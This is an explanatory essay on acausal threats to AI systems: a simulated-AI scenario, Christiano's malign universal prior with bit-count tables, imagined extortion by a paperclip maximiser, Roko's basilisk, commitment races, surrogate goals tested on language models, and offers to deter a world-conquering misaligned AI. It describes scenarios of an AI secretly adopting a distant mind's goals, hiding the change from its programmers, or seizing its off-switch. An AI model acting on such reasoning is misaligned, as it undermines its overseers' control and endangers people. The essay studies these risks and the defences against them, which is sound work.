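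Whether the AI recovers from false alarms depends on how it counts the possibilities. An AI that crossed off each simulation whose predictions failed would recover quickly. If it acted only on what it thought more likely than not, every error would eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities by weight. If it started out 99.999% confident that it was in a simulation, it could be wrong at most 16 times. But an AI might never recover if, at every moment, it counted anew all the observers it could not distinguish from itself. The simulator could run a million copies that all remember the same hundred false alarms, and the AI would be as confident as before at its next decision.

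Christiano saw that as a reason to reject the counting rule. He argued that giving every observer equal weight is "a critical learning failure". He contrasted this with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns by considering every computable way of predicting its inputs. Some quite simple ways of predicting those inputs predict as if the simulation argument were wrong, and because they are simple, AIXI has to give them a fair amount of weight. It is debatable whether AIXI would put the chance of a simulation at 50% or 99.999%, but it would not reach the extreme certainty that counting a vast number of copies can produce. He doubted that existing machine-learning techniques would reach it either.

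Learning from errors helps only if the errors are survivable. The AI that makes crystals cannot test its belief until it does something its real programmers would object to. If it is powerful enough by then, they may not be able to correct it a hundred times, or even once. So Christiano's remedy for the strong regime depends on solving the weak one first.

He doubted that Yudkowsky's rule against thinking about aliens would work. In a comment on the Arbital entry, he wrote that if humans can imagine these scenarios, it seems "pretty futile" to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering them. He was much more optimistic that straightforward strategies could prevent the problem itself, and he attributed the disagreement to different expectations about how such AIs will be built.

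### When the belief is true

Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the belief is an error at all. If an AI will fall for the attack only when it correctly forecasts that distant superintelligences are running millions of copies, he would expect them to run millions of copies. Simulating an AI from before an intelligence explosion, when AIs are still fairly weak, would take almost none of their resources. Running no copies would take even less, but if the AI models them well enough to see through a bluff, they will run the copies.

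This is a problem for any safeguard that removes false beliefs. If the copies are real, the AI's estimate of how many there are is correct, so the safeguard will not remove it. Yudkowsky concluded that a solution has to work even when a million indistinguishable copies actually exist.

Christiano responded that calling such beliefs true or false takes too much philosophy for granted. If a million simulated copies and one original all conclude "I am in a simulation", a million of them are right and one is wrong. As a group they are very well calibrated, but the original is the one that can harm Earth. Its makers want it to behave well here and don't much care how accurate its copies are in another universe. For that purpose, a rule that is wrong only for the original is a bad rule, even though it is right for the million copies.

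Yudkowsky's point also has a more relaxed reading. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes the intuition that if good reasoning leads an AI to take simulators seriously, we should take them seriously too, so "it's not really an attack at all". The essay later reports a partial change of mind. In any case, the intuition does little to reassure an AI's makers, because although perhaps humans should also give some weight to being simulated, that doesn't mean an AI should serve whoever wrote the simulation.

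### Defences

Arbital suggests that designers be wary of any AI that could cause a catastrophe purely because of what it believes about its surroundings. They could add a check that depends on a direct input, such as whether a switch is on. The AI can tell the switch's position whatever it believes about who controls it. People on Earth can press the switch, and no distant superintelligence can make the AI believe that they haven't. An AI that must stop whenever the switch is off will therefore stop even if it is certain that its programmers are simulated. The operators in Christiano's weak regime rely on this kind of control.

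A check of this sort restrains the AI without telling it what people want, so it can't fully replace goals about the programmers' intentions. It also has to be more than a reward, because an AI that only wanted the switch to be on would have a reason to take control of it.

Yudkowsky also hoped for alarms that would go off when an AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences imagining how to hack it. Such an alarm could go off in time, because the attack can't work until the AI has had that thought. But it would require some way of reading the AI's thoughts, and it would have to distinguish this thought from harmless ones, such as those involved in answering an astronomer's question about aliens.

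Another option is to let the AI believe that it is probably a copy but act as if it were not. The unsimulated AI may shape the future of a large region of space, while each copy affects only a simulation that might end at any moment. When the odds of being a copy are 10,000 to 1, as in the example above, an AI should still act as if it were on Earth if its choice matters more than 10,000 times as much there. This works for an AI that already knows what it values, but is much less help to one that has to find out by asking what its programmers want. That AI's goals would depend on whether it is a copy, and it has no common scale for comparing the stakes in the two cases.

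Designers could instead try to make the AI ignore simulation hypotheses from the beginning. Vanessa Kosoy uses "metacosmology" for the study of which civilisations might exist and what simulations they might run. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggests that it could in principle help designers build an "atheist prior", a set of starting assumptions that excludes simulators, but warns that this might be very difficult in practice. The designers would need to define simulation hypotheses exactly, and an attacker could exploit any that the definition missed. Knowledge of metacosmology can also be a risk, since how much of it a superintelligent AI has determines how far potential simulators can influence the AI.

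*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers the same danger for predictive language models. Such a model can be thought of as predicting what certain "cameras" will record, where the cameras are whatever process collects its data. The model avoids the danger if it represents the cameras as particular physical devices on Earth, because it will then never predict what a simulated camera would show, since that is a different camera. If it leaves open what its cameras are, it may conclude that a simulator produces its data, and it could start predicting that the people running the simulation are about to alter the world.

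Choosing the model's prompts carefully does not solve this, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. Prompts that describe unlikely events make the problem worse, because a lucky result from a random number generator is the sort of convenient event that happens in simulations. Training might produce the safer kind of model by itself, because keeping track of possible simulators does not improve the model's predictions during training. But if the model learns a very general method of searching for explanations of its data, the search will also produce hypotheses about simulators as a side effect.

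## Civilisations imagined inside an ideal predictor

Distant minds could distort the answers of a predictor that has no goals and does not model whether it is one of many copies. In 2016 Christiano argued that this would happen even to an ideal predictor, which has unlimited computing power, considers every possible explanation of its data and favours the simplest. His argument concerns the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. A prior is a rule for how much to believe each explanation before seeing any evidence.

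### Short programs count for more

In the universal prior, an explanation is a computer program that prints a string of ones and zeros, such as the recording from a camera. A program L bits long has a weight of

2⁻ᴸ

which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string x is the total weight of all the programs whose output starts with x:

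P(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ

To predict the next bit, the predictor discards the programs whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far and compares the weights of the rest. After 0101, the probability that the next bit is 1 is P(01011) ÷ (P(01010) + P(01011)).

In theory this works very well. On any sequence that some program generates, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). That length depends on the programming language (strictly, on the choice of "universal machine", a computer that can run any program), but switching languages changes it by at most a constant. However, this guarantee limits only the number of mistakes, not when they happen or how much damage they do.

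A program's running time doesn't affect its weight. A 100-bit program that simulates a universe for a trillion years gets twice the weight of a 101-bit program that finishes in a second. Christiano's argument depends on this, because simulated universes can have inhabitants.

### How planners get into the prior

Mark Xu sets out the argument at more length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using programs that predict what a person will type next. Such a program could simulate the person and the room, or the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The program that simulates the whole universe may be the shortest of these, because the universe began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now, although the program must also specify where to find the person. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and copy the typing from their simulation.

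This method is indirect, but the program for it might still be the shortest. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add the command that runs it. If the awkward language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly every short program would bypass them.

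Christiano starts from the fact that very simple laws can produce a universe with life. Some living things make plans, and given enough time the planners spread until they control most of their universe. They discover that their physics is simple and realise that a short program could therefore generate their universe, so their actions affect the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. Some of them want to influence other universes. They look for places where somebody uses the prior to make an important decision, work out what data that person will have seen, and write it out somewhere in their own universe. A short program that generates their universe and reads out that spot then predicts the person's data perfectly. When the decision comes up, the planners write whatever will lead the person to choose what the planners want. For example, if the person is deciding which program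 to write and run next, the planners could answer with one that recreates them in the person's universe.

The universal prior covers every program, so its predictions depend on what the planners would write, even though nothing travels between the two universes and nobody has to run the planners' universe. An ideal predictor therefore cannot follow Yudkowsky's rule against thinking about aliens unless its designers change the prior.

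### Counting the bits

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory uses the prior to predict the feed from one of its cameras. A program that generates our universe and reads off the camera's feed takes 300 bits, mostly to specify where the camera is. The manipulators' program has to specify a universe with planners in it and the place to read their message. If planners try this in only one in a thousand such universes, specifying one of those takes another 10 bits. The program must also specify which data stream the planners copy.

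| What the program specifies | Honest program (bits) | Manipulators' program (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A simple universe with planners | 0 | 60 |
| Where to read their message | 0 | 20 |
| Planners who decide to try | 0 | 10 |
| Which data stream to output | 300 | 190 |
| Total | 300 | 280 |

The manipulators' program is 20 bits shorter, so its initial weight is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as large. More data doesn't change this ratio, because both programs make the same predictions until the crucial moment. The predictor is then 99.9999% confident in whatever the manipulators wrote. When the prediction fails, the predictor discards their program, but the laboratory has already acted. The guarantee allows many more mistakes than this one.

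The manipulators' lead comes from the fourth row. The honest program has to pick out one camera from all the places in the universe where data could come from, including the inside of a star. The manipulators only consider data that feeds into important decisions by people who use the prior. Christiano calls this advantage the "anthropic update". Here it is worth 110 bits, more than the 90 bits needed to specify the manipulators' universe, message and motivation.

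Nobody knows whether the real saving would be large enough. Xu guesses that planners would care only about users whose choice of machine makes the planners' own universe simple, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, that saves another 10 bits. To estimate the bits needed, Xu looks at Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have reduced its rules to about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading out a cell, and puts the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

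On those figures the manipulators lose, because a saving of 30 to 40 bits is too small to offset 128. The saving could be larger, since a camera that guides decisions is no easier to locate than any other spot on Earth. If only one data stream in a quadrillion matters, ignoring the others saves about 50 bits more. Xu argues instead that any program that fits the data behind an important decision would be at least a million bytes long, which leaves plenty of room for a universe with planners, but this doesn't make a program with planners shorter than the honest one.

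Some objections to the argument are easier to answer. A program that predicts correctly and then deceives doesn't need extra bits to specify the switch, because the planners decide for themselves to deceive. Xu argues that planners with opposite aims need not cancel out, because a hundred equally influential universes could each interfere with a probability of 1%, a penalty of only about 7 bits each. Christiano thinks competition doesn't make the attempt pointless either. If few planners interfere, each gains a lot of influence, so more will join in until manipulators have most of the weight.

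### Writing on a tape that nobody can read

Michael Cohen objected that the planners could never find out what they were writing. In his description, each program is a machine that computes the universe and its planners on a work tape and prints its predictions on a separate output tape, which it can write on but never read. Nothing on the output tape affects the planners' universe, so they can't run an experiment to learn which of their actions prints a 1. For every machine that prints a 1 in response to some event, an equally short machine prints a 0 in response to the same event.

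The planners can infer only that, if somebody is using their universe to make predictions, those predictions have been right so far. Cohen thinks this would persuade them to carry on as normal. A deliberate error would lead the user to discard their program, and planners who believed their existence depended on that program would regard making the error as suicide.

Christiano replied with a story in which the planners are our own descendants. They discover that a Turing machine (a very simple kind of computer) with 22 states could generate all of physics. They have simulated astronomical numbers of civilisations, and know that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define its universal prior. They begin to suspect that they exist in somebody's calculation, and devote a tiny fraction of their resources, over a billion billion years, to trying to influence it, though they never learn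 whether they succeed. They work out the simplest ways to read data from their universe and write messages that as many of these methods as possible would pick up, using unprecedented particle collisions, giant structures or vast numbers of cameras.

These planners are guessing, but Christiano argues that the honest program has the same problem, since reading a particular camera is also only one of a huge number of ways to get data out of a universe. The doubt over ones and zeros halves the weight of both programs, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Planners who try to be easy to read should do better than a camera whose makers never thought about it. The planners live later in history, in a bigger and busier universe, which makes any one spot harder to specify, but Christiano thought this was a small disadvantage.

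Cohen also pointed out a rival to both programs. The planners gain their advantage by considering only data that matters to important decisions. A program could apply that restriction directly, without simulating any planners, and it would then contain nobody with a motive to deceive. In the example above, it would need 190 bits for the data stream plus however many it takes to define an important decision. If the definition takes fewer than 90 bits, this program outweighs the manipulators'. Cohen estimated the costs as follows:

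| Requirement | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Planners emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for planners | 96 | |
| Applying the restriction directly | 30 | 18–100 |

The direct program is 66 bits shorter, which gives it about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight. Cohen later lowered the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵.

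Christiano thought some of these bit counts were too high. The two decisions together take 20 bits, which implies that only one civilisation in a million would try, and he found that surprisingly low. He also suggested that a program could find the planners' messages by scanning many universes for signals built to stand out. He was confident that such signals are easier to specify than predictions that matter to important decisions. Cohen tentatively guessed that the difference is at most 8 to 15 bits.

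All of these figures are guesses, and an error of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. Cohen allows 18 bits for a universe with planners, while Xu's figures for the Game of Life add up to about 96. That difference alone is larger than the lead Cohen gives the direct program. We can learn from the exchange what the argument depends on, but not which kind of program carries the most weight.

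### Nobody can compute the ideal

Another objection is that nobody can use the universal prior, because nobody can compute it. Some programs run for ever without printing anything, and no general method can identify all of them. A program that has printed nothing after a million years might still print the right answer a year later. The planners live in universes that computers can generate, so they can't compute the prior either, or simulate anyone who does.

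The planners could look for people who use a practical approximation. But a practical method has to favour fast programs, and the program that generates the planners' universe is extremely slow. The planners can therefore influence only the ideal prior, which nobody uses, and not the methods people use. They would also have trouble looking ahead. To simulate a predictor that considers their universe, they have to simulate a copy of that universe inside the simulation, along with countless irrelevant galaxies. The copy runs more slowly than the original, so by the time it reaches the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment is in their own distant past.

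Defenders of the argument reply that planners don't need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress the officials without building a copy of the government. Theorists also often study an idealised case and then correct for its differences from the real one. That approach fails when the idealisation leaves out what matters. An engineer who treats air as frictionless misses the thin layer of slow air next to a wing and miscalculates the forces on the wing.

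The objection from speed seems right for AI systems that people can build. Any system with a deadline has to penalise slow programs, and simulating a universe until it produces a civilisation is extremely slow. But the honest program in the example is also too slow, because it generates our universe. A time limit rules out both programs, so the predictor has to choose among programs that take short cuts.

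The planners also need a reason to interfere. When nobody runs their universe, their influence on the predictor is acausal, so planners who follow causal decision theory (CDT) would see no point in it. Christiano accepts that the manipulators have less weight in the prior if few planners reason in the required way, and that the argument fails if none do. He suggests, however, that a predictor reasoning about the prior might simulate the early history of some civilisations to see whether they commit to interfering. A civilisation that thinks it may be in one of those simulations has an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment.

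### The choice of language and a partial change of mind

A lead of 20 bits in one programming language could be a deficit in another. Carlsmith, who finds the universal prior appealing but far from proven, points out that somebody could choose a machine on which the shortest programs predict that a desk is about to turn into an elephant. Enough evidence would correct any such choice, but that might be more evidence than anyone ever gets. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes the choice of machine as a long-standing open question with no answer in sight.

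To pick a language in which manipulators need long programs, designers would have to know which universes to penalise. Kosoy saw the same difficulty in building an "atheist prior". The manipulators would also concentrate on predictors whose language suited them. Carlsmith lists this kind of manipulation among the oddities that a defender of the prior may have to deal with, but doesn't treat it as a decisive objection.

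Cole Wyeth used to think that a predictor which took simulators seriously would be reasoning well. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth says the argument is more plausible because Solomonoff's method gives no special weight to the possibility that a machine inside the universe is doing the predicting. Anybody who built such a machine would know that its data came from sensors on an inhabited planet, but the ideal predictor has to use bits to learn this. Simulators trying to manipulate the predictor avoid using most of those bits because they are only interested in decision-makers.

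Wyeth can't tell whether specifying the manipulators' laws of physics takes more bits than it saves. Their universe must also be simple, and it must produce intelligent life without a program that spells out what intelligence is. Life has to arise fairly early, because specifying a very late date takes extra bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators whom they can't fully predict.

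Even manipulators who met all these conditions would lose influence over time. Their program has to specify when they interfere, and only a limited number of moments are simple to specify. Each time such a moment passes without interference, the predictor discards some of the manipulators' programs. Wyeth expects this to be slow, so the manipulators could keep some influence for many years, particularly around important decisions. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and isn't sure whether the question matters for AI alignment.

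### Predictors that people can build

Developers train a language model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until it predicts text well, not by considering programs in order of length. The model also has far too little computing power to simulate a universe. But training has the same gap as Solomonoff's guarantee. It measures accuracy on past data, so it can't distinguish a model that will always predict honestly from one that will do so only until an important moment.

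Two readers of Wyeth's essay argued over whether a computable predictor would be safe. One proposed limiting the length and running time of the programs, and noted that this version has a similar limit on its total errors. The other replied that the search might settle on a program that is itself a predictor with its own goals, and that such a program could wait any length of time before making a false prediction. This reader was willing to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the error limit rules that out.

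A model can also reason about simulators without containing any. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers this possibility, in which a model that leaves open what its "cameras" are may conclude that a simulator produces its data. The bit counts suggest that this is more likely if training favours short explanations of an anonymous stream of data, because the bits needed to describe the real camera in detail then count against that explanation, as they do for the honest program. It is less likely if the model has already learned from its training text how people on Earth write and collect documents, because it can then describe its real source in few extra bits. Nobody has measured which of these cases a large model resembles more.

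The AI safety organisation LawZero has proposed a predictor that should have no motive to deceive, because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions (Bengio, Richardson, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). Its developers would train it on a fixed set of statements, each marked as a verified fact or as a record of who said what. They would never reward or select it for what happens after people act on its answers. A guardrail would withhold any answer that raised the predicted odds of a serious harm by too much.

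The proposal includes a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose a predictor were picked from those that score about equally well in training, with training playing no part in the choice among them. R is the highest chance, at any score, that it would be dangerous, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that chance. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

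This addresses predictors that develop goals of their own, but Christiano's manipulators would be inside the explanations that training is supposed to find. The target of training is the set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner would reach from the prior and the data, and the proposed prior strongly favours short descriptions, as Solomonoff's does. If manipulators dominated those beliefs, a predictor that matched the beliefs perfectly would make no errors in training but would still mislead people at the crucial moment. The guardrail might fail then too, because it relies on the same predictor's estimates of harm.

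Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee relative to these ideal beliefs, and it holds only if a predictor with those beliefs would be safe behind the guardrail. They also assume that mechanisms capable of a difficult, coordinated harm make up only a small part of a broad space of possible models. Christiano's argument challenges that assumption, because a very short program can produce coordinated behaviour by generating planners without describing them.

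Parts of the design should still make manipulation harder. The records of what people said include a source and a date, so an explanation of the data needs to specify less about where it comes from. The system also expresses part of its reasoning as plain-language statements and estimates how likely each one is to be true. If it came to believe that simulators were producing its data, its operators should be able to read that belief among the statements, provided the system can put it into words.

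## Extortion by a mind that the AI only imagines

An AI could change its goals to satisfy a blackmailer that exists only in its model of the universe. In Arbital's example, an AI thinks about a paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI predicts that this mind will do something terrible unless the AI immediately adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. The AI works out both the demand and the threat by itself, without receiving any message.

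The maximiser can't reach Earth, but it might create great suffering in its own universe, and an AI that cares about suffering anywhere would want to prevent that. The maximiser also can't see whether the AI complies, so it acts on a prediction of what the AI will do.

### A small game of threats

Suppose the AI loses 10 if it complies and 100 if the distant mind carries out its threat. Suppose also that the mind gains 10 if the AI complies and loses 1 if it carries out the threat.

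| | AI complies | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Mind threatens | AI −10, mind +10 | AI −100, mind −1 |
| Mind doesn't threaten | AI 0, mind 0 | AI 0, mind 0 |

Refusing every threat is the better policy for the AI, even though refusing looks like the worse choice once a threat exists. If the AI imagines the threat and only then decides what to do, it complies, because it would lose 10 by complying and 100 by refusing. The mind predicts this and makes the threat. If the AI refuses every threat, the mind can only lose 1 by threatening, so it has no reason to threaten, and the AI loses nothing.

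As with the termite letter, an AI that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) gives in and an updateless AI refuses. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) also refuses, unless it suspects that the mind is simulating it and could punish it directly.

The AI doesn't have to refuse every time. If it complies with probability p, the mind can expect to gain

10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

from threatening, which is positive only if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, develops this idea from Yudkowsky's novel. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A player who considers $5 fair should accept an offer of $4 slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5, and would have done better to offer a fair split.

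How often a victim can safely give in depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. In Samin's version of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a crash leaves each driver 100 worse off. A driver can then swerve 97% of the time without making it worthwhile for the other to insist. In the game above, the mind loses only 1 by carrying out its threat, so the AI must refuse more than ten times in eleven to make threats unprofitable. If the mind threatens anyway, giving in the rest of the time reduces the AI's average loss only from 100 to about 92. A superintelligence with vast resources would probably lose little by carrying out threats, so giving in occasionally would help the AI little.

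### Roko's basilisk

This kind of blackmail became notorious in July 2010, when a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their spare income to reduce them. Expecting the punishment would make people give more. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The ban made "Roko's basilisk" famous, and outsiders assumed that LessWrong's users believed the argument. According to the site's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, most of them rejected it. Yudkowsky later explained that he hadn't thought Roko was right, but feared that some variant might work and thought nobody would benefit from reading about it.

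The entry gives several reasons to worry less. Once the superintelligence exists, punishing people for their past choices uses up resources and can't change those choices. A superintelligence with a logical decision theory might see a reason to punish them anyway, but it would do better if people believed the threat and it never carried it out. Its victims would therefore need to know its reasoning well enough to rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail even if they tried. People can also make threats much less attractive by credibly committing never to give in.

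Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy* describes a society of distant civilisations that influence one another's norms, partly by refusing certain kinds of trade. Extortion would be an obvious thing for them to refuse, though nobody knows whether this society exists.

Yudkowsky's point about knowledge protects people much better than it protects AIs. A human can't model a superintelligence in enough detail to tell a real threat from a bluff. An advanced AI might be able to, and in the paperclip example, it can.

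### Why refusing is harder than it sounds

An AI has to recognise a threat before it can refuse it. One reader of Samin's essay pointed out that a borrower who ignores "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" will end up worse off. Samin agreed that this isn't a threat in the relevant sense, because the bank repossesses houses for its own benefit and not to influence borrowers. Similarly, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that fell naturally, but not one that somebody rolled down the hill because they expected drivers to swerve.

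This test is difficult to apply to an imagined mind. Suppose a distant civilisation will support happy lives only if the AI does it a favour. That is an offer if the civilisation would otherwise have supported none, and a threat if it would have supported them anyway. The AI can't observe what the civilisation would otherwise have done, so it has to rely on its own model, and a small error in that model could make an offer look like a threat. The difference matters because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains, giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, while successful bargaining doesn't encourage anyone to harm you.

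The AI might also face a mind that has already committed itself. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Among such agents, whoever commits first has a huge advantage, like a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window. For minds that never meet, "first" refers to the order in which each one learns about the other. An AI that studies a distant mind before settling its own policy may discover that mind's commitments and give way to them. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought much.

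Commitments made in ignorance can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define a fair split slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war. Promising to back down if the commitments clash may not help, because an opponent who expects you to back down has a reason to demand more (DiGiovanni, 2026, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*).

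Yudkowsky believes that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they face a committed opponent. His own policy is to accept unfair offers with a set probability, however early the other side commits. In an earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni objected that this works only if the other side chooses its policy in response. If one side refuses to base its policy on the other's for fear of exploitation, the other may refuse for the same reason. Two updateless agents could then be back in a game of Chicken, choosing simultaneously. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but thinks many people are too confident of this.

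In the small game, how much this matters depends on f, the share of possible threateners that make their threats whatever the AI's policy is. An AI that always refuses loses an average of 100f per possible threatener, while one that always complies attracts all of them and loses 10 to each, so refusing is better if f is below one in ten. Nobody knows what f would be among distant superintelligences, and the threshold would change with the size of the threat.

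In a commitment race, an agent that doesn't simulate the other side can't be swayed by its threats, but it also can't see which commitments will conflict with its own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the proposal might stop a small clash from escalating into disaster.

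### Making threats less harmful

If an AI can't prevent every threat, its designers can try to limit the damage when someone carries one out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes giving the AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that otherwise matters to no one. His example is preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. If the AI takes a threat to make the sphere as seriously as a threat to kill people, an extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead. The AI complies as often as before, so the extortionist loses nothing by switching. If the AI refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a useless sphere rather than deaths. In the small game, the real harm falls from 100 to 0, while the AI still acts as if it were 100.

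The AI must not resist threats more readily just because the harm is no longer real, or the extortionist will return to the original threat. It also shouldn't waste effort on preventing spheres that have nothing to do with threats. The extortionist must also believe that the AI cares about the sphere. Baumann thinks convincing the extortionist may not be a problem between advanced AIs that can simulate each other faithfully. A distant mind would already have to model the AI closely to predict whether it would comply, and an accurate model would include the surrogate goal.

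Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that the AI would not want to keep such a goal. Once it cared about the sphere, it would have a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate. Baumann replied that the AI could commit to keeping the goal. An updateless AI wouldn't need to change its goals. It could take threats about the sphere seriously because that is the best policy.

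Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In one version the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount. The researchers wanted the models to give in equally often to both threats.

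Simply telling the models to adopt the goal worked badly. Two other methods worked much better. One was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model checked for a threat to burn money, translated any such threat into the ordinary version, and then answered the translation without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. When a scenario involved burning money but no threat, it changed the probability of the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

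Oesterheld and colleagues used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats until the researchers instructed them not to. The models could only give in or refuse, and every threat arrived as text in a prompt. A threat that an AI works out for itself might appear only in the middle of its reasoning, where a check on incoming prompts would miss it.

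Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. In another example, two sides that would otherwise fight over territory hold a lottery instead, and each has the same chance of winning as it would have had in a war. They avoid the destruction without having to agree on what would be fair.

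*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies bargaining between computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its favourite, there is no meeting and both get 0. But they could use programs that first work out what would happen by default. If that would be a clash, and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they switch to it.

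The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, they lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate at least this far. Each is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which is one where no player can do better without another doing worse. Here that payoff is 1. The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly. Distant minds would have to infer each other's programs, and a wrong guess could prevent the agreement.

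Developers could also rule out these remedies by accident. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda gives the example of a strict rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed every human, no one could approve the change, so the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. A ban on thinking about distant minds might also stop an AI from seeing why it needs a surrogate goal, although its designers could build one in from the start.

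### Ignorance or skill

Ignorance and refusal work equally well against a blackmailer that predicts its victim correctly. An AI that never thinks of the threat won't comply with it, and neither will one that always refuses, so the blackmailer gains nothing by threatening either. An AI is most at risk if it imagines the threat in detail before deciding how to respond. Yudkowsky recommended both ignorance and refusal in his angry reply to Roko. He thought that agents should accept all beneficial trades with distant minds and ignore all blackmail. But until somebody could prove formally how to do this, he wanted people not to think about distant blackmailers in detail.

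No such proof exists yet, so the risk of extortion is a good reason to keep an early task AI away from the subject, especially if none of its jobs require it. But this protects the AI only while it remains ignorant of the subject, and a more capable AI is more likely to come across it by itself. Designers can partly prepare for this without solving decision theory. The paperclip maximiser demands that the AI rewrite its goals and deceive its programmers, and designers can train the AI to refuse such demands whatever reasons it thinks of for complying.

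This training wouldn't help against a demand that looks innocent, such as favouring one kind of research over another. An AI that may eventually model distant minds therefore needs a settled policy on threats before it begins. It will also need the skill to tell extortion from good offers, so that it refuses only the extortion.

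## Simulation offers and threats made to a misaligned AI

Humans might want a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, to worry that a distant mind is simulating it. An AI that had taken over the world and had no use for people would give up very little by sparing them, because Earth is a tiny part of what it could reach in space, but it would still need a reason to do so. A distant mind could provide one by rewarding AIs that spare people or punishing AIs that kill them. This works only if the AI thinks about such minds, so Yudkowsky's rule against thinking about aliens would prevent it.

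Let p be the probability, in the AI's view, that somebody is simulating it to test how it treats people. Let R be its reward for passing the test, and c what it gives up by sparing people if its world is real. If it gets nothing for failing the test, sparing people is the better choice when

pR > (1 − p)c

Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure its world is real, and sparing people would take a billionth of its resources. It would still accept the offer if the reward were worth more than about a millionth of those resources, provided it weighs outcomes in proportion to their probability.

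### Nelson's promise to test rogue AIs

Rolf Nelson made the first known proposal of this kind on an online forum in 2007. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) quotes his aim of making a rogue AI doubt whether its observations are "real" or "simulated". Nelson promised that if people built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the rogue AI they might have built instead. If the simulated AI destroyed humanity, the friendly AI would switch it off. He also promised to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best in 2007, and to act as if he had made that one. Turchin points out that a rogue AI might not believe Nelson would ever have a friendly AI to ask.

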